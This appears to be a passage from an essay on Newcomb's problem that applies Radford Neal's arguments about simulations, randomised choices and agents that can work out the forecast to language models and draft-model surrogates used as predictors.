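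The difference between a copy and a surrogate also matters to a causal agent, because Neal's argument for taking one box against a simulator depends on the agent's chance of being the simulation. If the agent is the real participant, taking one box costs it $1,000. If it is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. With even odds, taking one box is better by $499,500 on average, however accurate the predictor is. Even a 0.1% chance of being the simulation is about enough to justify taking one box, provided the simulated agent cares what the real one receives. Causal decision theory's advice to take both boxes therefore assumes that the agent is almost sure it isn't the simulation.

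An agent would probably have less reason to suspect that it is a small surrogate. Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation that is indistinguishable from the original when experienced from the inside, yet is right only 70% of the time. Neal also says that if a simulation had no consciousness, participants would know they weren't simulations and should treat its forecast like a statistical one. By that reasoning, a causal agent should take both boxes when the predictor is an ordinary draft model. Neal adds that the right decision for an AI may differ from the right decision for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

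### Agents that randomise or work out the forecast

Nozick ruled out random choices by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent chooses at random. Neal finds this restriction arbitrary, and it would be awkward to apply to language models, which often sample their words at random.

In one of Neal's examples, half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart and forecasts each group's likelier choice is right 80% of the time and has a J of 0.6. But a participant who knows that they chose the probability of 0.8 can infer that the box is full, however their random draw turns out. The draw gives that participant no further evidence, so J is 0 for them, and both theories recommend taking everything if they are still free to reconsider after the draw.

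A predictor with a perfect acceptance rate can still predict decisions poorly. Suppose the agents in the same population are language models, and the predictor runs an exact copy of each one with new random numbers. Every token the copy drafts would pass the sampling rule, so the acceptance rate would be 1. But a single answer from the copy would have a J of only 0.36, because the copy's random draw adds noise. Running each copy many times and forecasting its majority choice would bring J back to nearly 0.6. If every agent had the same probability of taking one box, J would be 0 with either method unless the predictor knew the agent's random seed, because nothing else would connect the copy's choice with the agent's.

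A participant can even gain slightly by randomising. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and forecasts the majority choice. If only one simulated participant takes both boxes, the predictor still forecasts one box. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.9998, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one.

A predictor has a more serious problem when the agent can work out the forecast. Neal discusses a philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked only whether she studies philosophy, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can deduce before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the box, so she should take both boxes under either evidential or causal decision theory.

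Surrogates are especially vulnerable to this because they take little compute to run. An agent that has a copy of the surrogate and its prompt can run the surrogate and read the forecast. According to Neal, Yudkowsky and Soares would still take one box when the contents are visible. Another agent might always do the opposite of the forecast, in which case no predictor could be right about it. The predictor can guard against such agents by keeping its method secret, as Neal suggests for predictors that use categories.

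Announcing a predictor's accuracy can change that accuracy, because people may choose differently when told the predictor is right 60% of the time than when told 90%. Neal's predictor therefore has to adjust the figure and gather new data until the announced accuracy is true. Neal thinks the figure would usually settle above the threshold, but admits that it could in principle fall to 50%. A surrogate would also need to be tested on an agent that has been told how accurate the surrogate is. Speculative decoding doesn't provide this test, because the target's text doesn't depend on information about the drafter.
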